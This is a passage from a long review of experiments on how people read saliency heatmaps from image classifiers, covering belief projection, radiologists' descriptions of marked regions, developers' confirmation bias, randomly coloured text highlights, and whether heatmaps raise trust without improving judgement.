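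The theory calls for asking people which regions would justify the label in their own eyes, but neither drawing group received quite that instruction. The true-label group was told to enclose the object itself, and the wrong-label group was told to enclose the regions they believed the robot had attended to. The researchers also removed people whose drawings strayed far from their group's average, including 95 of the 160 in the true-label group, because a pilot study had suggested that such people were not paying attention. They had preregistered a stricter cut-off and relaxed it after it removed too many people, but the results were similar with either cut-off.

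Without a heatmap, participants chose the true label 73% of the time, as one would expect if they projected their own judgement onto the network. The next table shows their prediction accuracy, or how often they correctly identified the network's answer, based on averages that the researchers fitted across photographs.

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap | Theory's prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
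| Network right | 86% | 83% | 84% |
| Network wrong | 33% | 47% | 45% |

The heatmaps helped people predict the network's mistakes but made their predictions slightly less accurate when it was right. The theory reproduced both effects without any information about which answers were mistakes. Even with the heatmaps, people did slightly worse than chance on the photographs that the network got wrong.

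Across the 89 photographs, the theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's actual prediction accuracy. This correlation overstates how well the theory performs, because much of the variation between photographs was already there without heatmaps, as the gap between 86% and 33% shows, and the theory takes that part directly from the answers of the group without heatmaps. A fairer test is whether the theory predicts better than simpler versions of itself.

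The researchers compared the full model with three ablated versions, each with one part removed or replaced. They fitted $\lambda$ on 88 of the 89 photographs, predicted the answers for the one left out, and repeated this for every photograph. The error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people choosing a label, averaged over the photographs.

| Ablated model | Change to the theory | Extra error |
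|---|---|---|
| Prior only | Ignores the heatmap | 0.014 |
| L1 norm | Adds up the differences between heatmap and marking, pixel by pixel, instead of using cosine similarity | 0.005 |
| Beta distribution | Replaces the exponential with a symmetric curve, so that a near-perfect match counts no more than a complete mismatch | 0.015 |

For scale, cutting a typical miss from 20 percentage points to 16 would lower this error by about 0.014. All three differences were statistically significant, but the comparison with the prior-only model matters most because it shows that similarity to people's drawings helps predict how a heatmap changes their guesses. Beating the beta model is weaker evidence for the theory, since hardly anyone would expect a perfect match to count for as little as a complete mismatch. The beta model did about as badly as ignoring the heatmap.

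Cosine similarity predicted people's answers only slightly better than the L1 norm. Yang, Folke and Shafto say that cosine similarity captures features people care about, whereas single pixels are too small to mean anything to a viewer. But cosine similarity also compares the two maps pixel by pixel. If a viewer marks a dog's muzzle and the heatmap marks only the ear beside it, the similarity is zero, although most people would call that a near match. A measure that gave some credit for marking nearby areas might predict people's answers better.

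On average the heatmaps raised prediction accuracy by 8 percentage points, but on 33 of the 89 photographs they lowered it. According to the theory, those heatmaps looked more like what people marked for the label the network did not choose. Even a faithful heatmap can lower accuracy this way, because the network may have used a region that people associate with the other label.

### The Bayesian Teaching experiment

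The same research group had already found signs of belief projection in a larger experiment. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) recruited 656 people online and kept the answers of 631. Each person guessed how a network would label 150 photographs, again choosing between two labels. Participants read that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. They got no feedback on their guesses during the task.

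In Bayesian Teaching, one of the proposed remedies for misreading, a program explains a network's classification by picking examples that would lead a simulated learner to the same one. In one trial, which resembled the invented example above, the network had classified a photograph of a barn with a weathervane as "flagpole". Participants who received the full explanation also saw two other photographs of barns and two of flagpoles, with a heatmap for each of the five pictures. The heatmap for the original photograph gave more weight to the weathervane than to the building.

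The researchers compared 66 people who received the full explanation with 76 who saw only the photograph and the two labels.

| Prediction accuracy | Photograph only | With examples and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Network wrong (100 photographs) | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Network right (50 photographs) | 85.3% | 78.9% |

People who saw only the photograph did no better than chance overall, but they were not guessing at random. Random guessing would give 50% in every row. Someone who always knew the true label and assumed the network had chosen it would score 100% when the network was right and 0% when it was wrong, or 33% overall. The participants' scores fell between these two patterns.

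The full explanation added both examples and heatmaps, so the rise from 49.8% to 55.0% can't be attributed to heatmaps alone. To separate the two effects, Yang, Vong and colleagues pooled all 15 versions of the experiment, which combined different kinds of labels, examples and heatmaps. Heatmaps made participants' odds of predicting the network's answer about 50% higher when the network was wrong, but about 40% lower when it was right. Examples made no reliable difference on average, but well-chosen examples did better than random ones on photographs the network had classified correctly.

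Half the heatmap versions used rainbow colours. The other half blurred the unimportant parts of the photograph and left the important parts sharp. The researchers tried blurring because colours can clash with those in the picture and a coloured layer leaves unimportant regions visible. They found no significant difference between the two displays. This fits the later theory, in which the viewer compares only the location of the marked regions.

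Some of the improvement on the network's errors may reflect general suspicion. Participants who merely became more doubtful would choose the true label less often, and their scores would rise because the other label was the right guess in two-thirds of the trials. By a rough calculation, if people who saw only the photograph had randomly switched enough of their true-label guesses to lose the same 6 points when the network was right, they would have gained about 5 points when it was wrong. The actual gain was over 11 points, so the explanations probably did help people tell errors from correct answers. But suspicious people would first switch the guesses they were least sure of, rather than switching at random, which could account for more of the gain.

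Yang, Vong and colleagues suggest that heatmaps highlighting parts of the image that represent neither category made people consider that the network might be wrong. That is plausible, but it conflicts with the equations published a year later, in which a heatmap that resembles neither marking has no effect. The equations would need an extra term to represent viewers doubting the network's answer when the heatmap matches both markings poorly.

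The high share of errors also matters when applying these results. Suppose a network is right 80% of the time and people predict its right and wrong answers at the rates in the table. Their prediction accuracy would fall from about 75% without an explanation to about 72% with one. The examples and heatmaps would improve prediction accuracy only if the network were wrong more than about 36% of the time. For the heatmaps in the 2022 experiment, which reduced accuracy less when the network was right, the same calculation gives a threshold of roughly 18%. Catching an error may be worth more than correctly predicting a right answer, in which case the explanations could be useful at lower error rates.

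### Two labels, familiar objects and averaged answers

Viewers can foresee a network's error much more easily when they are offered two labels. A person looking at a barn would hardly think of "flagpole" unless the experimenter had suggested it. In the invented example, the heatmap raised the viewer's belief in flagpole to 0.65. If the viewer had started with a prior of 0.001 for flagpole and the rest for barn, the same heatmap would have raised that belief only to about 0.007. Outside an experiment, viewers have to think of the wrong answer themselves, often from among hundreds of classes.

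The theory also works only if viewers know what they would mark. Nearly everyone does for a barn or a toaster, and excluding people with unusual drawings made the agreement stronger. Someone who can't tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier wouldn't mark the two breeds differently, so they have little to compare the heatmap with. Yang, Folke and Shafto acknowledge that the theory also can't be used to make predictions about a photograph until people have drawn on it.

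The experiment tested the theory on group averages. It combined one group's average guess with other groups' average drawings to predict the average guess of a fourth group, and no participant both drew a marking and read a heatmap. A predicted belief of 0.65 in "flagpole" matches a result in which 65% of people choose it. But if every viewer held that belief and picked the more probable label, 100% would choose "flagpole". The 65% could also come from a mix of people who became certain after seeing the heatmap and people who ignored it.

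There is some evidence that people do differ in this way. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's answers from tables of data, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine. In one version, each number came with a score for how strongly it supported the AI's answer, and the display set negative scores to zero, as Grad-CAM does. Participants read these scores in three different ways:

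- Some looked at the numbers with the highest scores and tried to remember earlier cases with similar values.
- Some worked out which answer each number favoured and added up the scores on each side.
- Some looked for patterns in the scores alone and ignored the numbers themselves.

A few participants became confused and stopped using the scores. When the display included negative scores, everyone who used the scores ended up adding them. Bin Rawshan and colleagues object that the 2022 theory and similar theories predict people's answers without describing the steps people take to reach them. Their own participants read tables and learned the AI's answer after each guess, so their strategies may not apply to photographs. Still, viewers may read heatmaps in several different ways even if a single formula fits the average viewer.

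### Projection or an expectation that the AI is right

People chose the true label 73% of the time. This fits belief projection, but it fits equally well with the simpler idea that people expect AI to be accurate, because they would then also guess that it gives the answer they believe to be true. Yang, Folke and Shafto themselves summarise the hypothesis behind this result as "Participants expect the AI to mostly be correct". People do seem to expect this, as *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that they tend to overestimate how well AI performs compared with themselves.

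The main additional evidence for projection in the 2021 experiment concerns familiarity. Seven raters judged whether they could match each pair of labels to the right pictures. On familiar pairs, participants predicted the network's correct answers better and its errors worse than on unfamiliar pairs, and heatmaps weakened both effects. Yang, Vong and colleagues conclude that people expect the network to succeed where they find the task easy. But someone who thinks the network is always right would produce the same pattern. If they can't tell which label is true for an unfamiliar pair of terriers, their guesses will be closer to chance, so they will predict fewer of the network's correct answers and more of its errors.

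People may also expect AI to find the same tasks easy or hard as they do, without expecting its wrong answers to match their own. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people take an AI's failure on a task that is easy for humans as strong evidence that it performs badly in general, and its success on a hard task as strong evidence that it performs well. Such a person would expect the network to recognise a barn and to struggle with terriers.

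Questions with no correct answer can separate projection from an expectation of accuracy. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, gave 300 people nine economic choices, such as how many of 100 tokens to bet on a 35% chance of tripling them. Participants then predicted what the language model GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and earned a bonus if they came close. In this bet, people wagered 32 tokens on average and predicted that the AI would wager 36, but it wagered 12. The stronger evidence of projection is that people who bet more also predicted a higher bet from the AI, by an average of 0.37 tokens for each extra token they had bet themselves. A similar link appeared in all nine problems.

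Expecting AI to be accurate can't easily explain this, since no bet is right for everyone. Participants also weren't just repeating their earlier answers. Those who had been generous in similar problems predicted a more generous AI in a problem they hadn't faced themselves, about giving away some of 200 tokens. When He and colleagues asked another 300 people to predict the choices of other humans, the link between people's own choices and their predictions was about as strong. People who used AI more often did not project their own choices noticeably less.

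These results make it more likely that people also project onto image classifiers, but the participants were predicting bets and gifts and saw no heatmaps. This uncertainty affects only part of the 2022 theory. Its equations take the prior from people's actual guesses, whatever the reason for them, so the evidence that viewers compare a heatmap with what people would mark holds whether or not viewers project.

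An experiment with photographs could distinguish between the accounts by offering viewers two wrong labels for an image the network had misclassified, such as "flagpole" and "church" for a barn. Viewers who only expect the network to be accurate would have no reason to prefer either label, while those who project their own thinking onto it would choose the mistake they could imagine making themselves.

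## What people read into a highlighted region

To compare a heatmap with the marking they would have made, viewers have to decide what feature the red patch represents. Suppose a network labels a photograph "woodpecker" and the heatmap is red over the upper part of the bird. The heatmap shows only where the evidence was, but most viewers name something they see there, perhaps a barred wing, and then conclude that the network recognised it.

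People name what they see in a highlighted region, then infer that the network responded to it. What they name depends on their eyes and training, so two people may name different things. The inference can be wrong even when everyone agrees on the name, because the network may have responded to something else in the same place.

### What radiologists saw in the marked areas

In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) studied the first step with specialists. They used a network that detects cancer in low-dose CT scans of the lungs, and made the heatmaps by occlusion, covering one small block of a scan at a time. From each of 20 scans, they took the slice where the heatmap was strongest and zoomed in on the marked region. Ten of the scans showed cancer and ten showed something benign. The network had missed two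 of the cancers and wrongly flagged three of the benign scans.

The readers were 36 radiologists at a conference, with an average of 11.5 years of experience. They drew rectangles around parts of the marked region and described each one in the words they would use in a report. They gave 1,009 descriptions, and a program grouped nearby rectangles into 41 areas. Only five of these areas (12%) got the same main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", from every radiologist who annotated them.

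Complete agreement is a strict standard. Each area had about 25 descriptions on average, and if 25 readers each had a 92% chance of choosing the usual label, they would all choose it only 12% of the time. The 12% could therefore hide a near-consensus. But average agreement was well below 92%:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Benign scans | 72% | 66% |
| Cancers | 70% | 50% |

The differences between right and wrong answers were not statistically significant. The areas with almost perfect agreement were all normal anatomy. Five showed blood vessels, and one lay by the diaphragm and ribs. Agreement was lower for the other areas, which include the nodules that a doctor would most want the heatmap to explain.

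The radiologists' descriptions of the nodules did not differ significantly between the two cancers that the network had called benign and the cancers it had recognised. Gandomkar and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that doctors can still see signs of cancer when the AI's answer is wrong. It also means that a good description of the tumour in the red area may explain nothing about why the network answered "benign". But the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence, because there were only two such scans.

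The study can't show that the heatmaps caused the disagreement, because no group described the same slices without them. The radiologists also knew the AI's answer, which may have influenced their choice of words, and they saw only one slice when they would normally look through the whole scan. The study does show that marking an area doesn't give experienced readers a common name for what is there. Gandomkar and colleagues suggest having a program attach terms from existing radiology reports to the marked areas. Readers would then share a name, but it would be a radiologist's name, and the network might have used something else in the area.

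### The picture or the caption

To test the second step, researchers need a network that uses evidence they already know. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained such networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed at the bottom. One network's captions always named the object. Another's were always random words, so they didn't help identify the object. Two more networks had captions that were sometimes wrong.

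The researchers then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that had relied on the captions would do badly. For cabs, all four networks had relied more on the picture. For cucumbers, what a network relied on depended on how reliable the captions had been in its training.

Fifty online workers judged the two extreme networks from heatmaps alone. Each worker judged one network over six rounds, which covered the three classes and two attribution methods. The methods were Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image. In each round, the worker looked at four photographs with their heatmaps, rated how important the picture and the caption each were to the network, and rated their own confidence.

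Workers who saw the heatmaps chose the right answer 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. For cabs, they thought the network trained with reliable captions had relied mainly on the caption. For the network trained with random captions, they saw no clear difference between the caption and the image, although its training had not rewarded it for reading captions.

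Some of this error must come from the heatmaps, because whenever one attribution method led workers to the right answer, the other did not, even though both were explaining the same network. Printed letters have sharp edges, so a method that follows edges will probably mark a caption whether or not the network uses it. The workers' mistake was being so sure of an answer that the heatmaps could not support.

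Other heatmaps may work better for this kind of question. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) ran a similar test with taxis and cucumbers, though the judges were probably AI models answering written prompts. They identified the more important feature 72% of the time with Grad-CAM heatmaps, 66% with Integrated Gradients, and 98% with the method that *Visual-TCAV* proposes. That method takes a named concept, such as the caption, and reports how much it contributed to each class, so the judges didn't have to infer what the network had used from a coloured patch.

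### Developers looking for faults

People who build AI systems use heatmaps to find faults in a network, and they draw some of the same unsupported conclusions. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, asked 18 machine-learning practitioners whether a classifier of ten bird species was ready for use. The researchers had planted faults in it. For example, every training photograph of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus and no others did, so the network learned to rely on the cactus.

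Each participant had an hour and thought aloud while using a tool that offered heatmaps, written lists of features and tables of the network's errors. Two-thirds found faults. The average was 3.5 faults, each with a sensible way to correct it.

Some participants also wrongly assumed that whatever the heatmap marked in a correctly classified photograph was a relevant feature, and that whatever it marked in a misclassified one was irrelevant. The planted faults show why these assumptions are unreliable.

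| Evidence the network uses | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the bird | The red plumage of a male pine grosbeak | The yellow plumage of a female pine grosbeak, which the network takes for an American goldfinch |
| Something else in the photograph | The cactus under a gila woodpecker | The cactus again, when a gila woodpecker sits somewhere without one and the network misses it |

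Under this rule, the cactus counts as a valid feature whenever the answer is right. Yellow plumage counts as an invalid one, even though female grosbeaks do have it. The network made that mistake because it had learned only the male's colour. Participants thought further about what the fault might be when the researchers warned them about the assumption.

Participants also tended to look only where the network made visible errors. Unless the researchers prompted them, they seldom considered that the network might be relying on bad evidence for a class it identified accurately, though some noticed such cases by chance while investigating an error. A heatmap for a correct answer can reveal this fault, but only to someone with a reason to examine it critically.

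One participant looked at a few images and decided that the network relied too much on colour for most species. They then looked at photographs of other species, took these as support, and stopped without working out which colours or species were affected or looking for other faults. Balayn and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence that fits one's beliefs and neglect evidence that could disprove them.

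Heatmaps make this bias easy to fall into because a highlighted region fits many theories. Every bird has a colour, so a highlighted patch on any bird fits the theory that the network relies on colour. It fits theories about beak shape or feather texture equally well. Seeing twenty more such heatmaps would make the participant more confident without testing the theory. A test needs an image for which the theories make different predictions, such as the same bird with its colour changed.

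Müller cites this study when listing confirmation bias among the risks of heatmaps for AI experts, but only one of the 18 participants stopped searching in this way. More participants showed a milder version, forming a theory from very few images and not checking it. Only two participants asked how the tool computed the heatmaps, and none considered that some of the marked pixels might be noise.

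It is unclear whether heatmaps made any of this worse. In earlier interviews, Balayn and colleagues gave practitioners a similar problem with few or no explanations, and most did not check their theories at all. Participants with the full tool checked more, but the tool offered much more than heatmaps, and the earlier interviews were not a proper control group.

### The same pixels for a person and for a network

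If viewers and networks used the same evidence, a region that is enough for one to classify an image should be enough for the other. Müller, Thoß and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* by blacking out 95% of each photograph and having both viewers and networks classify what was left. The 60 photographs showed six kinds of scene: lighthouses and windmills, offices and dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields.

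They chose the visible 5% in four ways. Two used data from 25 people in an earlier study, who had classified the full photographs while a camera tracked their gaze and had also outlined the most relevant area. The other two applied the attribution methods Grad-CAM and XRAI to a ResNet-152 network. XRAI divides the image into connected pieces and ranks each by its influence on the output.

In the stricter of two experiments, 24 new participants saw a label, such as "office", and then a fragment, and said whether the two matched. Mismatched fragments came from the most similar kind of scene, so a piece of a dining room followed "office". The network received the same fragments and chose among 365 kinds of scene. Each cell in the table gives people's error rate, then the number of photographs out of 20 for which the network's top five answers included the right one.

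| Source of the visible 5% | Lighthouses and windmills | Offices and dining rooms | Deserts and wheat fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's gaze | 4.0%; 7 | 6.2%; 0 | 12.9%; 1 |
| People's outlines | 4.2%; 16 | 9.0%; 0 | 10.4%; 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0%; 6 | 6.0%; 0 | 15.0%; 3 |
| XRAI | 7.5%; 10 | 16.2%; 0 | 19.4%; 0 |

People had a much easier task because they chose between two answers, while the network chose among 365, so the two numbers in a cell can't be compared directly. The black mask may also have disrupted the network, as artificial filler did in the deletion tests. How the numbers change across the table is more informative than how high they are.

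The indoor scenes show how a viewer can overestimate how much information a region gave the network. In dining rooms, Grad-CAM tended to mark the dishes on the table. People who saw only such fragments rarely misidentified the room, but the network couldn't identify a single office or dining room from the Grad-CAM fragments. It did better as the researchers uncovered more of each photograph. Viewers might naturally think that the network had recognised the room by its dishes, when these were probably only part of its evidence.

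A region can also be more useful to the network than it looks. XRAI often marked chair seats, table legs or a dark computer screen, which people found hard to identify. Yet once about a quarter of the photograph was visible, the network recognised indoor scenes better from XRAI's regions than from those of any other method. A viewer might therefore have dismissed the better explanation because it marked chair seats.

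Viewers' ideas about what matters to the network are sometimes right. For lighthouses and windmills, the network did best with the areas people had outlined, and clearly better than with those the two attribution methods had picked out from its own workings. Müller and colleagues found that Grad-CAM often marked the lower part of the building and left out the more distinctive top. A viewer who assumed that the network needed the top of the lighthouse would have been closer to the truth than one who trusted the heatmap.

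The gaze fragments showed much the same things as the outlines, and people did about equally well with both for these buildings, but the network recognised only 7 photographs from gaze fragments and 16 from outlines. Müller and colleagues suspect that the network had trouble with the shape of the gaze fragments, which were scattered blobs. People ignored the shape and looked at what was in the blobs. The study covers one network and ten photographs of each kind of scene, so the exact ranking of the methods may not hold for other networks or photographs.

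### Fine maps, coarse maps and colours

Whether a heatmap used colours or blurring made no significant difference in the Bayesian Teaching experiment, and Müller likewise concludes that the choice of attribution method and display had surprisingly little effect on people's performance.

In *Evidence-based XAI*, Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024) varied the detail and colouring of heatmaps that doctors used while looking for spinal fractures in X-rays. Doctors, especially experienced ones, diagnosed more accurately with finer heatmaps, which marked smaller anatomical landmarks, than with coarse ones. A colour scheme designed to carry meaning was intuitively appealing, but doctors were less accurate with it than with traditional colours.

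Finer heatmaps aren't better by every measure. *Spot the Relevance* (Cabitza, 2026) found that heatmaps of medical images were significantly more clinically relevant when they came from layer 4 of a network than from layer 3, even though later layers usually give coarser heatmaps. This doesn't contradict the result on diagnostic accuracy, because Cabitza's study measured how well a heatmap picks out what matters medically. Even the better heatmaps in the study fell short of the areas that experts had marked.

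### When the colour is random

In all these experiments, a misreading could come from the viewer or from a heatmap that described the network badly. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues removed the second possibility in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) by highlighting text in random colours. They showed 50 online workers 150 short sentences from reviews, such as "Best Electrician in Florence". The workers believed that an AI was judging whether each review was positive or negative, and that a redder word had influenced it more. They rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the AI, on a scale from 1 to 7.

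The colour already showed how important each word was, so nothing else about the word should have changed its rating. Colour did have by far the largest effect, so people mostly read the display as intended, but several other things also affected the ratings. People rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, perhaps because a long word has a larger coloured box. They also rated words as more important in short sentences than in long ones.

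Workers also gave higher ratings to words with a strongly positive or negative meaning, regardless of colour. Schuff and colleagues think people were partly answering the easier question of which words they themselves would have used to judge the review. For example, one worker gave a full stop coloured red only a 3, commenting that they couldn't see why it would be important. The worker had been asked how much it mattered to the AI, though the comment might be a sensible objection to a poor explanation.

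Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, who believed the AI was checking facts. A third version had 60 workers and used colours from Integrated Gradients applied to a real language model. The table shows which properties had a statistically significant effect on the ratings.

| Property | English, random colours | German, random colours | English, real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
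| Strength of the colour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the sentence | Yes | Yes | No |
| How late in the session the sentence came | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the colour within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | Yes | Not tested | No |
| How common the word is | No | No | Yes |
| Capital letters, position in the sentence, grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

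Apart from colour, only word length had an effect in all three versions. The effect of positive or negative meaning, which comes closest to showing that viewers project their own judgement onto the AI, did not reappear with real scores, so the evidence for it is weaker than the comments suggest. Both effects were also small compared with the effect of colour, and none of the versions used pictures. A large object in a photograph gets more colour than a small one, as a long word does, but it is not known whether viewers overrate it for that reason.

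The third version also included two other displays. One replaced the colours with a bar for each word, in a separate area that gave every word equal space. This removed the effect of word length but left most of the other distortions. The other display kept the colours but adjusted them to cancel the expected errors, making a word paler if people were likely to overrate it. This stopped the ratings from drifting over the session, but word length then distorted them in a different way.

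## Whether heatmaps raise trust and agreement without better judgement

The workers who rated randomly coloured words only had to say what had mattered to the AI. Outside such experiments, a heatmap usually comes with an answer that the viewer has to accept or reject. A heatmap that makes people more willing to accept answers can do good or harm, depending on whether the answers they accept are correct.

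### Three things called trust

Researchers use the word "trust" for different measurements. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as psychological confidence in a system and reliance as practical dependence on it. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) measured both by asking people how much they trusted a model and counting how often they changed their own answers to match the model's.

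Stated trust is what people report on a questionnaire. Agreement is how often they accept the AI's answer, right or wrong. Correct judgement means accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones, and it can stay the same while stated trust and agreement rise. In the invented example below, a network labels 100 photographs, 70 of them correctly, and a viewer accepts or rejects each label.

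| | Right labels accepted (of 70) | Wrong labels accepted (of 30) | Agreement | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 49 | 12 | 61 | 67 |
| Persuasive heatmap | 56 | 19 | 75 | 67 |
| Informative heatmap | 56 | 5 | 61 | 81 |

With the persuasive heatmap, the viewer accepts 14 more labels than with no heatmap, but seven of these are right and seven are wrong, so the number of correct judgements stays the same. With the informative heatmap, the viewer accepts as many labels as with no heatmap but makes 14 more correct judgements. A researcher who measured only agreement would wrongly choose the persuasive heatmap.

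A viewer can also make more correct judgements without getting better at telling right labels from wrong ones. Suppose the network were right on 90 photographs and the viewer accepted right and wrong labels at the same rates as in the first two rows. Correct judgements would then rise from 69 to about 76 with the persuasive heatmap, because accepting an accurate network's label is usually correct. But the viewer would also accept about six of the network's ten errors instead of four. Overreliance, the acceptance of wrong answers, therefore has to be counted separately.

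### Believing the network when it is wrong

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) made that count in *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations), a set of tasks for comparing explanation methods by testing them on people. They ran 19 small experiments with 50 online workers each. Two of their four methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps. BagNet is a network that scores many small pieces of an image separately and adds up the scores for each class, so its heatmap is part of the calculation.

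In one task, participants saw a photograph with the explanation for the network's answer, and said how confident they were that the answer was right. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants couldn't check the label against the picture. They used photographs from ImageNet and from a collection of 200 bird species, which few people can tell apart.

| Heatmap and photographs | Right answers believed | Wrong answers believed |
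|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72% | 67% |
| BagNet, birds | 76% | 58% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 71% | 55% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66% | 64% |

People believed more than half of the wrong answers in every row. If right and wrong answers had been equally common, participants would have judged 51% to 59% of them correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. BagNet had no consistent advantage, although its heatmaps always accurately show how the network adds up its evidence.

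Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong answers. The study's design doesn't support that conclusion, because no group judged the answers without an explanation. The researchers left out such a group because they reasoned that, with the class names hidden, its members would have had nothing relevant to look at. But the group's replies would have shown how often people say "correct" by default. People tend to expect AI to be accurate, so the default could easily be 60%, in which case the heatmaps added nothing.

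*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) raises a different objection, that people differ too much in how they put numbers on vague qualities for such detailed ratings to be reliable. It mainly criticises *HIVE*'s tests of the other two methods, which explain an answer by pointing to similar patches in training images. The objection affects the table above less, because those percentages depend only on whether a participant leaned towards "right" or "wrong".

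In a second task, participants saw four heatmaps of the same photograph, each for a different class, and picked the one for the correct class, so they could not just say yes. With Grad-CAM, they chose correctly 71% of the time when the network had identified the bird correctly, but only 26% of the time when it had not. Guessing would give 25%.

Participants were also asked which of the four classes the network had chosen. When the network had misidentified the bird, they got this right 54% of the time, twice as often as they found the correct class. Perhaps the heatmap for the network's preferred class tends to look the most convincing whether or not that class is correct. If so, the heatmaps could give viewers some idea of which answer the network favours without helping them notice when that answer is wrong.

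Participants still valued the explanations after learning how little these had helped them. Near the end of the study, Kim and colleagues told participants how well they had done, and their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5. Participants then said how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to use it instead. On average, they wanted its accuracy to be 6.2% higher for low-risk uses such as naming birds, and 10.9% higher for high-risk uses such as driving. The question invites people to ask for higher accuracy, so the exact figures mean little.

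*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (2021) compared heatmaps with a simpler aid, the training images most similar to the one being classified. It tested people on everyday ImageNet photographs and on the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, using both natural images and images altered to fool the network. Overall, heatmaps helped people no more than the similar images did. On dog breeds, people working with the AI and its heatmaps did worse than the AI alone.

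We can't tell from that last comparison how much of the harm came from the heatmaps, since people may make a good classifier's answers worse even without them. It does show that putting a person with a heatmap in charge of an AI's answers is not automatically a safeguard. The difference between the tasks makes sense, because most people can check "espresso" by looking at the photograph, while someone who doesn't know the breeds has little besides the heatmap to go on.

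### Content or mere presence

If heatmaps make people more likely to believe an answer, they could do it in two ways. The content may persuade viewers because the red patch is where they would have put it. Or the AI may seem competent just because it gives any explanation at all.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, trace the second idea to an experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues published in 1978. People granted a small request more often when it came with a reason, and an empty reason worked nearly as well as a real one. When the request had greater consequences, people paid attention, and a real reason worked better.

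The two accounts lead to different predictions about bad heatmaps. If people respond to what a heatmap shows, one that marks the wallpaper should lead to less trust than one that marks the face. If they respond to the mere presence of a heatmap, both should lead to about the same level of trust, and to more than no heatmap would. Testing this takes three groups, with one shown sensible heatmaps, one shown faulty heatmaps and one shown none.

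Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, had all three. They asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. Most groups also saw a network's prediction, which always came from the same network, so that only the explanation varied. There were three kinds of heatmap:

- Sound heatmaps came from the network that made the predictions. They marked mostly the eyes, lines on the face, and the mouth and nose.
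- Faulty heatmaps came from a second network. Chu and colleagues had trained it on photographs in which the brightness of the background varied with the person's age, and its heatmaps often marked the background as well as the face.
- Random heatmaps had nothing to do with any network. A program scattered blobs near the edge of the picture.

| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
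| Face only | 10.0 |
| Face and prediction | 8.4 |
| Face, prediction and sound heatmap | 8.0 |
| Face, prediction and faulty heatmap | 8.5 |
| Face, prediction and random heatmap | 8.7 |
| Face and prediction from "Pat", a robot character, with no heatmap | 8.0 |

Seeing the network's prediction made people more accurate, but adding heatmaps made no reliable difference. People were as accurate when the network had a name and a cartoon face as when they saw the sound heatmaps. The network on its own was off by 8.5 years, so people who saw its predictions did about as well as if they had copied them.

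Chu and colleagues also measured how far each guess was from the network's prediction. They call this trust, though it measures agreement. Compared with the group that saw only the prediction, people shown sound heatmaps guessed an estimated 0.4 years closer to it, while those shown faulty or random heatmaps guessed 0.5 years further away. None of these differences was statistically significant.

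Faulty heatmaps hardly lowered agreement, which is consistent with the presence account. But that account also predicts that showing any heatmap should bring guesses closer to the network's prediction than showing the prediction alone, and no heatmap reliably did. A simpler explanation is that most participants used the predicted age and ignored the heatmap. One participant who had seen random heatmaps wrote that the AI did badly at recognising faces, "but the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

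The heatmaps were also hard to use in this task because they showed how strongly each pixel had influenced the prediction, but not in which direction. Someone who saw red around the eyes couldn't tell whether wrinkles there had raised the network's age estimate or smooth skin had lowered it, so they had no reason to move their own guess up or down.

This experiment doesn't rule out the content account either. Errors, agreement and ratings all followed the order it predicts, with sound heatmaps doing best. The data are also compatible with a real effect, since random heatmaps could have pushed guesses up to 1.5 years away from the prediction, which Chu and colleagues call sizeable. They designed the experiment to detect a one-year difference in the average guess, so it could easily have missed a difference of half a year.

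Participants rated the explanations 5.4 out of 7 with sound heatmaps, 5.1 with faulty ones and 4.7 with random ones. These scores are surprisingly high for heatmaps that marked blobs beside a person's head, but participants were asked in a single item whether the explanations were easy to understand and seemed reasonable. They may have found such a heatmap easy to understand without finding it reasonable.

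The heatmaps also did not help people notice when the prediction was bad. When the person was accurate and the network was not, seeing the prediction made the person's error about 1.1 years larger. With any kind of heatmap added, the increase was between 0.8 and 1.2 years. Chu and colleagues wondered whether their description of the network's accuracy was making people overlook the warning in the faulty heatmaps, so they hid the description from two more groups. The faulty heatmaps still had no reliable effect.

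### When poor highlights cost trust

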